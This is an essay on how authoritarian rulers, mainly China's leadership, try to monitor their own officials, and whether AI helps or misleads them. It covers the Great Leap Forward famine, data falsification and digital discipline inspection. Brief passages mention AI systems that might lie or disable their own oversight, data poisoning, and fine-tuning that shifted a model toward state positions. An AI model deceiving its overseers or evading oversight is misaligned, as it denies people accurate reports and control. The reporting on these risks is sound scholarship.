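# AI as a tool for authoritarian rulers to monitor their own officials: China's AI priorities, openness to restraint and the concentration of power

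## Why rulers of centralized states are badly informed

The rulers of a large centralized state see little of it themselves. They rely on subordinates for information about harvests, budgets, pollution and unrest, and many subordinates have reasons to hide bad news, theft or disloyalty. AI gives rulers new ways to check. Software can compare an official's figures with instrument readings, search financial records for signs of graft, or score officials' performance. Most public debate about AI and authoritarian government concerns surveillance of citizens, but rulers can also use the same technology to monitor their own officials. Most of the evidence about this use comes from China, where the Communist Party appoints officials at every level.

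### The principal-agent problem and the dictator's dilemma

Economists call this difficulty, which is much older than computers, the principal-agent problem. A superior (the principal) relies on a subordinate (the agent) who wants different things and whose actions the superior cannot fully observe. The problem is mild for a shop owner with one assistant, because the owner can check the till. A government in Beijing cannot check every county's accounts itself, so it has to send inspectors, who also have their own interests and cannot be fully observed.

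Firms and democracies also face this problem, but dictatorships seem to handle it worse. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of the research, Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators nearly always become cut off from accurate information, because the people around them are loyal but not competent. Ministries, advisory bodies and intelligence services that gather and sift information in a democracy often fail to do so under a dictator.

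One reason is that the more people fear a ruler, the less truth the ruler hears about support, discontent and failure. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this trap the "dictator's dilemma". *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) illustrates it with the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, guests begged him to sing after dinner, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. He had no way of finding out whether he played well. Wintrobe infers that the more power a dictator has, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

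Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the idea into a formal model and found that the conclusion holds only sometimes. In the model, a popular ruler always receives public applause. An unpopular ruler is more likely to receive it as repression rises, because frightened people applaud. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone initially gives the ruler a 40 percent chance of being popular. Applause raises that estimate to 87 percent if only one unpopular ruler in ten receives it, but to just 43 percent, barely above the starting point, if nine in ten do.

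The ruler must then either mobilize the security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or hold back and risk being overthrown. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, misled by decades of cheering crowds, held back in late 1989 and was executed within four days of the crowd first jeering him. But a strong repressive apparatus also makes mobilizing easier. In the model, the most repressive rulers mobilize whenever they are in doubt, and they survive. A badly informed ruler can therefore stay in power for a long time, while other people suffer most of the harm.

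Wintrobe's dilemma is about what subjects really think. Officials feel the same fear, and they also write the reports. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) models a ruler who corrects course in proportion to the gap between plan and reality, while advisers understate that gap. The key assumption is that their deception never shrinks, because an adviser who suddenly turned honest would seem to have presided over a sudden collapse and would lose the job or worse. In the model, control works for a few months to a year, and then the country drifts off course for years while the ruler believes that things are going tolerably well. Much of this result follows from the assumption. When Putkaradze lets advisers occasionally report honestly, while the numbers are small enough to hide the correction, the system becomes more stable.

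### How China's center judges its officials

A cadre is an official of the Chinese party-state, whom the level above appoints and promotes. The levels run from the center through provinces, cities and counties down to townships. Because each level has limited information about the one below, it judges cadres largely by targets. Scholars usually sort these into soft targets, hard targets and targets with veto power, where one failure cancels good results elsewhere. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that this ranking no longer describes the system well under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012. Cadres are still scored, however. Wang reports that one county in Hubei province based 40 percent of each leading cadre's 2016 score directly on the result of the organization that the cadre ran. Such a rule gives leaders a strong reason to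 care about their organization's figures but little reason to question them.

Promotion is partly a contest among officials of the same rank for a few higher posts. Targets tend to rise as they pass down the levels of government. A province that must deliver 5 percent growth may ask its cities for 6, and a city may ask its counties for 7. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) documents this pattern in provincial and city data and explains it as signaling, in which superiors set high targets to show subordinates how much they care about growth. Xi has warned that officials who "escalate targets layer by layer" would answer for it, according to *Xi Focus* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua.

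Reports to the ruler pass up through the same levels of government that targets pass down through, and officials at each level can alter them. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) compares internal messages between a Chinese monitoring agency and the officials above it with complaints that citizens had posted online. City officials were less likely to pass a complaint upward when it accused them of embezzlement, graft or violence than when it concerned pollution or schools, according to Stanford News (2018). This limits the usefulness of online complaints, which are meant to give superiors information that their subordinates might withhold.

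### When it pays to lie

A small model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a county official has missed a target. Admitting the shortfall costs the official an amount T, such as a lost promotion. A lie costs nothing unless someone discovers it, which happens with probability p, and then the official pays a larger amount F. The expected cost of lying is p × F. An official who thinks only about career lies when

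p × F < T, or equivalently p < T / F.

Suppose the penalty for admitting failure is T = 10 and the penalty for being caught lying is F = 50. The official lies if the chance of discovery is below 10/50, or 0.2. If the ruler doubles the penalty for failure to T = 20, the official lies if the chance is below 0.4. A 0.3 chance of discovery used to keep the official honest, but now it is too low. Harsher punishment of failure therefore calls for more monitoring, and without it the ruler receives reports that are more favorable but less accurate. Doubling F as well would bring the threshold back to 0.2, but a ruler who already jails or ruins people for lying can't make the punishment much harsher.

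In practice, neither T nor p is fixed. T depends on what rivals report, because an honest official falls further behind when competitors inflate their figures. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, a study of Chinese cities, found that political rivals push each other to exaggerate, and that exaggeration raises the chance of promotion. Exaggeration grows over a city leader's first term and peaks in the last year. The study also found reasons to exaggerate less that the simple model leaves out. A good result this year brings a higher target next year, and a leader who can still blame a predecessor has less need to lie.

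The chance that a lie is exposed, p, shrinks as more offices separate the official from the ruler. If evidence of a lie has to pass through three offices, each of which forwards it with probability 0.6, it reaches the top with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. That is just enough to keep the official in the first example honest. With a fourth office, the probability falls to 0.13, and the official lies. Automated pollution monitors are meant to bypass those offices by sending readings straight to the center.

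### The Great Leap Forward famine

The worst known case of such distortion began in 1958, when Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rapid industrialization and collective farming. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of between 16.5 and 45 million deaths in the famine that followed.

In the model's terms, Mao first raised T. In early 1958 he attacked senior colleagues who had urged caution, including the premier, Zhou Enlai, and made them confess their errors in public. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts and enthusiasts were promoted. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials then competed to announce record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield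 of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September the record claim for rice, in Guangdong, was about 450 tonnes per hectare. All 22 provinces in the paper's data overstated their grain output for 1958, by amounts ranging from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

The leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was false. Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, explicitly allowed for exaggeration when he told Mao that the harvest would be 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. A superior who knows that subordinates exaggerate can discount their reports, but has to guess by how much, and even Tan's worst-case figure was nearly double the recalculated harvest.

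The state bought grain from the countryside by compulsory procurement, and from 1958 it based the amounts on estimates of the coming harvest. In 1959 output fell by 15 percent while procurement rose by at least 10 percent. China exported 4.16 million tons of grain that year, the most of any year in the 1950s and 1960s. Mao had worried about what to do with the surplus and proposed planting less, so the area sown with grain shrank by about 10 percent as yields were falling.

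Hardly any other source could have corrected the reports. The government had closed private grain markets, so there were no rising prices to signal a shortage. Newspapers were covering the sputniks, and local officials staged central leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign and the false reporting in 1959, Mao purged him, which raised T again. In late 1960, after news of mass deaths in one Henan prefecture had reached him, Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

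It is hard to test whether the center knew about the famine, because we can't directly observe what Mao knew. Fan and colleagues infer that it did not from how each level of government handled grain. The center decided how much grain left each province. After 1958, provincial officials decided how much procured grain to sell back to villages that had run short. If both levels knew of the famine, harder-hit areas should have sent out less grain and received more back. In 1959 and 1960, provincial officials did sell back more grain where the famine was worse, though they did not report the famine. Transfers out of the provinces did not respond to it until 1961, and in 1959 the harder-hit provinces sent out more grain than usual.

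This is good evidence that the provinces acted two years before the center did. It shows that the center was ignorant only if the center would have acted had it known the truth. Fan and colleagues argue that it would have, because Mao's party depended on peasant support, he had about 16.5 million tons of grain in store in 1960, and he reversed most of the policies in 1961. But the center seems to have been inattentive as much as deceived. Fan and colleagues also record that a few reports of shortage reached Beijing in 1959, and that the center told the senders to find a solution and later accepted their word that they had.

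Meng and colleagues explain the famine without relying on false reports. They calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass starvation, so the deaths came from its uneven distribution. Procurement quotas were based on past production and could not adjust to a bad harvest, so the state took too much food, most of all from the most productive regions. They estimate that this rigidity explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. They also note that the central government blamed local over-reporting at the time, which shifted blame away from itself. Fan and colleagues reply that procurement had adjusted to floods in 1954 and 1956 and stopped following the harvest only in 1959 and 1960, when false reporting was at its worst. The two accounts could both be partly right, and Fan and colleagues do not estimate how many deaths false reports alone caused.

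### Ruling by a few statistics

After Mao, China's leaders wanted better facts and better-educated officials. In *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace describes how Beijing governed through a "limited, quantified vision", using a handful of summary statistics, above all gross domestic product (GDP), to steer a country too large to observe. According to the summary of his argument in Programmable Mutter's *Dictators are plagued by information problems too*, this system produced real growth, but officials neglected whatever the center did not count, falsified the figures it used, and shut down channels for complaints. Building unneeded housing raised local GDP, and the debt fell due after the official had moved on. Scholars still argue over whether results or factional ties decide promotions, and few have seen the score sheets used to rate officials.

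Local officials still falsify data. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes three cases that the party publicized in June 2026. In one of them, the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about 416 million US dollars). It charged three state-owned companies for 15 plots of land they had originally received for free, booked the payments as revenue, and then returned the money as "compensation". One plot went through this cycle as many as 18 times. This kind of falsification is harder to catch than an invented harvest because the payments were real.

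The cases belonged to a party-wide campaign on how officials should understand "performance", which ran from February to August 2026. State media told cadres that "cold, hard numbers" were not its only measure, as quoted in The Star's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* (2026). When the campaign closed, Xi called for better assessment systems, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). Some of Beijing's measures in effect lower T. When Liaoning province admitted to faked data and reported negative growth in 2017, Xi praised the poor figures as "truly good-looking" because they were authentic, according to Xinhua. Other measures, such as publicly shaming cities like Nanning, act on F.

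The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) explains that the center once let cadres meet their targets by almost any means, but has also come to rely more on inspections from above. Much of this work is done by the party's discipline inspection system, which polices its members and officials under the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI). Meanwhile, new measures have led to new kinds of fakery. The CCDI criticized the city of Qiqihar for setting a hard target for "likes" on its social media posts, which led hospitals and schools to make their staff document that they had clicked, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s anti-graft watchdog calls out local governments for ‘diseases’ of bogus businesses*.

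### Party, police and secret journalism

Dimitrov (2023), in *Dictatorship and information*, argues that communist rulers were especially good at building institutions to get around the dictator's dilemma. His two main cases are Bulgaria from 1944 to 1991 and China from 1949 to 2019. Party organizations reported on the popular mood, and state security ran networks of informers. Journalists at the state news agency also wrote secret reports for the leadership, such as the Bulgarian Telegraph Agency's classified bulletins, which covered discontent. Citizens volunteered further information through complaints.

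Dimitrov treats the overlap among these channels as a remedy for the principal-agent problem. A ruler who hears about the same strike from the police, the party and a reporter can compare the three versions. An official who wants to hide the strike must fool or recruit all three, which raises p in the lying model.

The remedy depends on the channels being independent, which they were not in 1959, and on their reach. Security services in both countries had trouble recruiting among ethnic minorities, the groups that most worried the leadership. Dimitrov also writes about discontent, among elites as well as the public, and a network that picks up grumbling in a factory may be of little use for measuring grain.

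It is difficult to judge from outside how well such channels inform Xi. In 2023 Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, said there were "strong indications" that Xi did not know everything his security forces were doing. Elisabeth Braw, who quoted the remark in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, interpreted it as an example of the dictator's dilemma. But Studeman gave no evidence in the remarks she quotes, and any leader of a country of 1.4 billion people would be unaware of much that happens there.

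### Reports, theft and loyalty

A ruler wants to know at least three different things about subordinates, and a method that works for one may fail for another.

Rulers need to know, first, whether their officials' reports are true. The weight of a harvest and the amount of soot in a city's air don't depend on what an official writes down, so a person or an instrument can in principle measure them.

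Officials who steal leave traces in bank accounts, land registers and contracts, but they work to disguise them, and the people who keep the records may be taking a share. The complaints that went missing in Pan and Chen's study were about this kind of wrongdoing. To police theft, the ruler needs access to records and someone willing to act on what they contain.

Loyalty is even harder for a ruler to observe, because it concerns what people would do in a crisis that has not happened yet. Records don't show it, and officials who know they are being watched for loyalty will perform it, as Nero's dinner guests did. Financial honesty isn't a reliable sign of loyalty either, since an official who steals can be devoted to the ruler who allows it, while a scrupulous one may be waiting for a better ruler. According to a review of Wintrobe's book for the Independent Institute, dictators buy loyalty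 much as firms do, by paying supporters more than they could earn elsewhere, but the ties among those supporters can let them enrich themselves at the ruler's expense.

Fear of betrayal also affects whom rulers appoint. Able subordinates are useful to a ruler but better placed to betray, so an insecure ruler may prefer loyal and less able ones. Egorov and Sonin have modeled this loyalty-competence trade-off formally. Such appointments make the first problem worse, because less able officials are less likely to notice when a report is wrong.

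The evidence on automated monitoring differs for false reporting, corruption and disloyalty. Air monitors can show that a city falsified its pollution data, but not who took a bribe to approve a polluting factory or whose side the mayor would take in a coup.

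## The view that AI lets rulers see past their subordinates

If a report becomes less accurate at every office it passes through, a ruler could try to bypass those offices. Some Western critics of the Chinese government think AI is making this possible, and the party's theorists agree and welcome it.

### One screen for many cities

One of the critics is Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) is mostly about how the police watch the public, but he argues that the same equipment lets Beijing see what local officials would rather hide.

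China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens. Cities and provinces bought their systems from different firms, and even within one city, police software is often incompatible with other departments' software. For the past fifteen years the government has been connecting these systems. Cameras and drones pick out faces and vehicles and send the data to a "city brain", software that combines it and displays the results in a command center. Hangzhou tracks cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the goods moving through its airports and railway stations.

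"One-screen governance" is the ambition to do this for whole provinces and eventually the country. Weber describes two regions that already share data across provincial borders: Beijing with Tianjin and Hebei (about 109 million people), and Shanghai with Jiangsu and Zhejiang (174 million). Together, these regions have a fifth of China's population. He expects a national command center soon.

Local officials could then no longer play down riots and accidents or exaggerate their successes. Weber writes that cameras and computers do not "angle to avoid punishment or gain promotion", though he adds "at least not yet". Beijing already keeps several rival security agencies so that it never depends on one of them for news. Camera feeds add another source, which local bureaucrats have had no chance to edit.

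Weber shows that the systems are being connected, but he gives no case of Beijing using them to catch an official hiding something. He notes that news from Tibet still travels up through layers of bureaucrats. The argument also works better for riots than for successes, since a camera can film a crowd but not a county's revenue. Even when the authorities are watching a crowd, they can fail to predict its growth. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometers at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities monitored the rides for weeks without foreseeing how popular they would become, then abruptly shut them down.

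### Yang's "Autocracy 2.0"

In *China: Autocracy 2.0*, the economist David Yang (2024) offers a broader theory of how China eased its information problem, in which technology plays a smaller part than one might expect. He contrasts two ways of running a dictatorship. Under Autocracy 1.0, as in the Soviet Union or Mao's China, rulers rely on fear. They learn little, because the more they repress the press, elections and civil society, the fewer sources they have. Under Autocracy 2.0, which China approached between the 1980s and the early 2010s, rulers give citizens, firms and officials a stake in economic growth and can therefore let more information circulate.

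For officials, the main device is the promotion contest. If Beijing wants growth and can measure growth, it can promote the leaders whose cities grow fastest and leave the methods to them. Those leaders use their local knowledge to further their own careers, so Beijing doesn't need that knowledge itself. Beijing can also treat a large protest as a sign that something has gone wrong and block the local leader's promotion without finding out what happened. Both devices reduce how much Beijing has to know, but they do little to make officials more truthful, and Yang acknowledges that published GDP figures are sometimes distorted.

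Yang argues that better technology lets a government have more of both information and control, which it normally has to trade against each other. His clearest example is the messaging service WeChat, which can hide a message from the recipient without telling the sender. Senders who don't know what triggered the censorship have less reason to censor themselves, so the state keeps learning what they think. Like most of his examples, this one is about the public, and he gives none in which software leads an official, such as a mayor, to report more honestly.

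Yang also doubts that Autocracy 2.0 will last. He writes that more than 4.71 million officials have been arrested or had their promotion disrupted in the anti-corruption campaign Xi began in 2012. Loyally carrying out central policy now predicts promotion much better than it used to, and local initiative counts for less. Technology could make a return to fear more attractive because it makes it easier to coerce officials as well as citizens, though by Yang's account fear deprived the earlier regime of information.

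### The party's "self-revolution"

The Communist Party allows no opposition party to expose its officials, so it says it must discipline itself, which it calls "self-revolution". In its decision of October 29, 2026 on strict party governance, the Central Committee (2026) named self-revolution and supervision by the people as the two answers to the historical cycle in which regimes rise and decay. It described the party as turning the blade inward and admitted that some party organizations fail to discover serious problems in time.

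The decision also calls for a deeper "digital discipline inspection" system to help with that failure, and scholars have spent much of 2026 explaining in party newspapers what this means. Xi often speaks of locking power in an "institutional cage". Shi Pengpeng's February article, *Digital Discipline Inspection and Supervision*, proposes building that cage into software. Approvals, budgets and state assets already pass through government computer systems, so the rules can be written into those systems and every step will leave a trace. Shi wants "one network" of data on how officials use their power, which inspectors could scan as a whole instead of following up individual tips.

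*The Sword That Cuts Inward*, an essay by the sympathetic commentator jeffxiong, uses this case to answer Western writing about digital repression, and names the *Journal of Democracy*, which published Weber's article. In it, jeffxiong writes that AI here "is not monitoring citizens—it is constraining power". The essay opens with Feng Jiang, an official in Zhejiang province who wrote technical specifications into tenders so that only his favored contractor could win. Software flagged a lighting contract because the winner, one of 26 bidders, had scored far above average with no obvious advantage.

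The official case is appealing because ordinary people are often the victims of petty graft. In a June article, *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization*, Gong Bihan wants the monitoring to concentrate on schools, health care, pensions and welfare funds. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted a scholar who said big data and AI had made the distribution of poverty relief much more transparent.

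But "constraining power" means constraining officials below the center. People's Daily (2026), in an article on Xi's thinking about party building, puts loyalty first among the duties of discipline inspectors. They are to uphold Xi's position as the party's core, make sure the center's decisions are carried out in full, and remove "two-faced" officials. This fits the claim that AI lets rulers see past their subordinates, because the system is designed to inform the center. It gives subordinates and the public no way to inspect the center. Inspectors also have to monitor some members of the public, since corrupt officials hide money with relatives and business partners. One scholar quoted in China Daily's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026) called for platforms that analyze family ties and shareholdings as well as flows of money.

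### Four ways to raise the chance of discovery

Together, Weber and the party's writers describe four mechanisms, all of which raise p, the chance that a lie is exposed. In the earlier example, where the penalty is T = 10 for admitting failure and F = 50 for being caught lying, an official lies when p is below T / F, or 0.2. The model also fits theft if T stands for the money an official gives up by staying honest.

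**Measuring without a human reporter.** When evidence had to pass through four offices, each forwarding it with probability 0.6, p was only 0.13 and the official lied. If a camera also sends pictures straight to Beijing and has an even chance of recording the event, the truth stays hidden only if both channels fail. The probability of that is 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.44, so p rises to about 0.56 and the official stays honest as long as T is below 0.56 × 50, or 28. The ruler could punish failure almost three times as harshly as before and still get honest reports.

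**Matching databases.** Some wrongdoing can't be detected from any single set of records. *Technology Helps Find Problems Precisely* (2026), an article in the discipline inspection system's own newspaper, describes a village in Hubei that had long leased out collective land too cheaply. The leaseholder also kept a farm subsidy that the contract assigned to the village, and turned out to be related to village officials. For a clerk who has only the leases, which show the low rent, or only the family register, which shows the kinship, p is close to zero. It rises when someone compares the two.

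A computer can do this for every village at once. In a November People's Daily article, *Using Digital and Intelligent Technology to Strengthen the Supervision of Power*, Wang Ran (2026) lists the records to be joined: officials' integrity files, financial transactions, company credit records and court rulings. Large AI models would add documents that were previously too unstructured to search. Wang expects this to produce leads "in batches". *Promoting the Deep Integration of Supervision and Governance* (2026), an article in the discipline inspection newspaper, reports that investigators in Nanning compared data on state companies' building projects, noticed anomalies, and caught several executives who had interfered in the award of contracts. The newspaper has a strong incentive to pick successes, so these stories are weak evidence of how often matching works.

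**Auditing every case instead of a sample.** *Digital Supervision Improves Research Governance* (2026), also from the discipline inspection newspaper, describes research institutes that split their spending on travel and conferences into small sums to avoid needing approval. Suppose an official splits one payment into ten, and auditors check a random 5 percent of payments. Each piece looks innocent alone, so the auditors need at least two of the ten to notice anything. The chance of that is

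1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.09,

which is well below the threshold of 0.2. Software that reads every payment has all ten pieces in front of it, and p then depends only on whether it recognizes the pattern. Gong proposes similar checks on all official approvals, with automatic warnings when one goes through unusually fast or skips a step.

**Replacing the human inspector.** Inspectors are few, and some are corrupt. An editorial in China Daily acknowledged that some discipline inspection staff had acted as a "protective umbrella" for corrupt officials. If an inspector has a 0.5 chance of finding the evidence but reports it only 30 percent of the times he finds it, p is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, and the official takes the risk. Software that found the evidence equally often and always reported it would raise p to 0.5.

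This last mechanism is the furthest from reality. Gong writes of "human-machine collaboration" and Wang Ran of intelligent assistance, so both leave people in charge of the cases. Weber quotes a similar maxim from Chinese police, "digital assistants, not digital deciders". The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, however, concluded in *Swatting Flies & Caging Tigers* (2026) that the CCDI was moving away from "purely human-led investigations".

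All four mechanisms deter officials only if officials believe they work. Feng Jiang said in his confession that he had been "quite worried" about the data his scheme would generate, but he rigged the tender anyway.

### What has to be true for this to work

The data have to be accurate, and an official who would lie to a superior may also enter false data or tamper with its sources. Wang Ran warns of "data poisoning", the deliberate corruption of the data that an AI system uses, as well as biased algorithms and models that produce false information. Matching records is particularly vulnerable to falsification because it looks for records that disagree. It might have missed the sham land sales that inflated Nanning's revenue, since the land records and the accounts could have agreed.

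Much of the data also has to come from the offices under supervision, which may not want to share it. In a study of digital discipline inspection, Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan (2026) write that the technology often fails to become part of inspectors' work, and that the tension between digital rules and how organizations actually operate worsens the barriers between organizations.

Central leaders also have to want the truth, even when it embarrasses them. Peng Dehuai criticized Mao accurately, and Mao purged him. Ignorance can even be useful to a ruler. Yang points out that delegating power to local governments lets Beijing blame them when policies fail, and surveys find that citizens trust the central government much more than their local one. Weber notes that one-screen governance would threaten this arrangement. Once people believe that Beijing can see everything, they may ask why it ignores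 their complaints. Leaders who want to keep blaming local governments might prefer not to look, or at least not to reveal how much they can see.

Finally, the ruler has to trust whoever runs the system. Bypassing four offices stops them from burying the evidence, but the system's operators can still delete an alert or raise the threshold that triggers one. Rulers used to protect themselves by having rival agencies report separately. If those agencies all come to rely on the same merged data, their reports will agree even when the data are wrong, and whoever controls the data can mislead all of them. Handing the job to AI would remove the human operators, but Weber worries that AI systems could lie or disable their own oversight, and that the security officials relying on them may not fully understand them.

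## The view that AI leaves rulers misinformed and more confident

An AI system can mislead a ruler even if nobody tampers with it. It learns from records, and in a dictatorship many of those records come from frightened citizens and ambitious officials. Since 2022, several political scientists have argued that AI may therefore leave dictators no better informed than before, but more confident.

### "Spirals of Delusion"

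*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes governments as feedback systems that adopt a policy, try to find out how it went, and adjust. In a democracy, elections, newspapers and opposition parties reveal much of the bad news. An autocrat who has suppressed these may hope to replace them with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. The historian Yuval Harari suggested in 2018 that this could work. He wrote that trying to concentrate all information in one place handicapped the dictatorships of the twentieth century but might become an advantage in the twenty-first.

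Farrell and colleagues reply that a system that learns from a regime's records will reproduce the regime's own assumptions. For example, software trained on arrest records to identify dissidents picks out more of the kinds of people the police already suspected, because those are mostly the people they arrested. The police then arrest the people it picks out, and the new arrests enter the records as confirmation. This also happens in democracies, but people wrongly singled out there have some chance of being heard when they protest.

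The loop would work the same way on officials. Suppose two provinces are equally corrupt, and one inspection in five finds a bribe in each. The leader distrusts the first province and sends it 600 of the year's 900 inspections, so inspectors find 120 cases there and 60 in the second. Software that assigns next year's inspections in proportion to past cases will again send 600 to the first province, and inspectors will again find 120 cases there. If the software instead sends four-fifths of the inspections to whichever province had more cases, the gap widens to 144 against 36. The leader now has statistics that seem to support the suspicion. The mistake is easy to spot by comparing cases per inspection, which are the same in both provinces, but someone has to make that comparison and tell the leader.

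The essay's best Chinese examples are about officials, though neither involves such a loop. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use the system. They punished a doctor who raised the alarm, and they kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Xi credited big data and AI with helping his campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials improved their statistics by moving poor villagers into city apartments. In both cases officials kept the truth out of the system, a principal-agent problem that predates the technology.

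Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". One of the essay's premises is also out of date. In 2022 the three scholars could treat transferring lessons from one field to another as an unsolved problem for AI, so a regime's software would have little information beyond what the regime had recorded. General-purpose language models are now trained on text from all over the world. A model trained on accounts of procurement fraud in many countries does not need the CCDI's case files to learn about it.

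### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

Farrell was writing to welcome a study that tested a similar argument on data. Its author is Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University (not the David Yang of "Autocracy 2.0"). Yang called his idea the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that the blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reprints. He argued that people who expect punishment stop saying what they think, so the more a state represses, the less useful information its data contain and the worse an AI system trained on those data will perform.

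Yang tested this on censorship. He collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored how politically sensitive they were with a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was larger during crises, when people said things they had previously kept to themselves. Giving the system more of the same posts hardly helped, but uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly because they contained the kind of talk that Weibo users avoid. Yang and Roberts (2023) concluded in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can help autocracies repress their own people.

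Foreign data have limits too. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points out that people in China evade censors with puns, homophones and other coded language that rarely appears on Western platforms. It adds that in academic simulations, foreign data helped but did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Chinese platforms still employ human reviewers for ambiguous posts. In 2022, protesters against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the software no words to match.

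Yang studied the public, and his result applies unevenly to officials. It applies well to disloyalty. A general who doubts the leader does not write those doubts down, so software for detecting disloyalty would have few true examples to learn from. Many of the recorded examples would be people who lost a factional fight, which is one way purges can corrupt military data.

Graft is different because officials cannot stop producing data the way a nervous citizen can stop posting. A county has to keep budgets, contracts and land registers to function. Investigators also have thousands of closed cases in which they know what happened, but these are a skewed sample because they include only officials who got caught. Software that learns from them will be good at finding people who hide money in ways investigators have already detected.

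### Models that learn from censored text

A ruler might also ask a language model to summarize officials' reports, but such a model has biases from the text it learned from. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, studied an early form of this problem using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. They computed one set of embeddings from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and another from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Words such as "democracy" and "freedom" were near very different adjectives in the two sets. By 2024, Baidu Baike had over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia had 1.3 million, according to Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*.

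Researchers have since measured how little state media it takes to shift a modern model, in an experiment published in *Nature* and reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They took Llama 2, a Meta model that had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 news items that followed a state script. Its answers were then more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 items described China as democratic.

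The bias may be worst in minority languages such as Uyghur, where the center most needs a second source of information. State media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web text available in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a survey of state media in the web data used to train language models. Dimitrov found that China's security services also had trouble recruiting informers among ethnic minorities, so they would have fewer human sources to check the model against.

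A chatbot could still supply some of what it withholds. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organize, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. They also refused some plain criticism, although they could distinguish it from organizing. A government that wanted franker answers for its own use could run a version without these refusals.

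A model can still give slanted answers after its refusals are removed. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official "information guidance", which means steering people toward approved views by choosing what to tell them. Developers had struggled to remove it, and even "uncensored" versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek gave guided answers.

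How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the study of concealed corruption complaints, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that Chinese models perform very well in many fields and that most of their work has nothing to do with politics. But politics can still disrupt an ordinary request. When she asked DeepSeek which section of the Great Wall to visit, the conversation reached Mao Zedong and the service deleted all of it, including the ticket information she wanted. A slanted view of democracy should make little difference when a model compares bids for streetlights, but it could matter a good deal when a model explains to Beijing why farmers in some province are angry. None of these studies tested models on officials' reports to their superiors.

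### False alarms and missed threats

Even with good data, the authorities have to decide when a suspicion is strong enough to act on. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". A system gives each person a risk score, and the authorities pick a cutoff above which they intervene. With a lower cutoff, they miss fewer real threats but target more innocent people, who resent it. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but the authorities still have to trade one off against the other.

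The choice is hardest when threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate. If that means it correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it flags about 10 real threats and about 10,000 innocent people (1 percent of 999,990). Only about one alarm in a thousand is right. The police can investigate them all, at great expense, or ignore the system.

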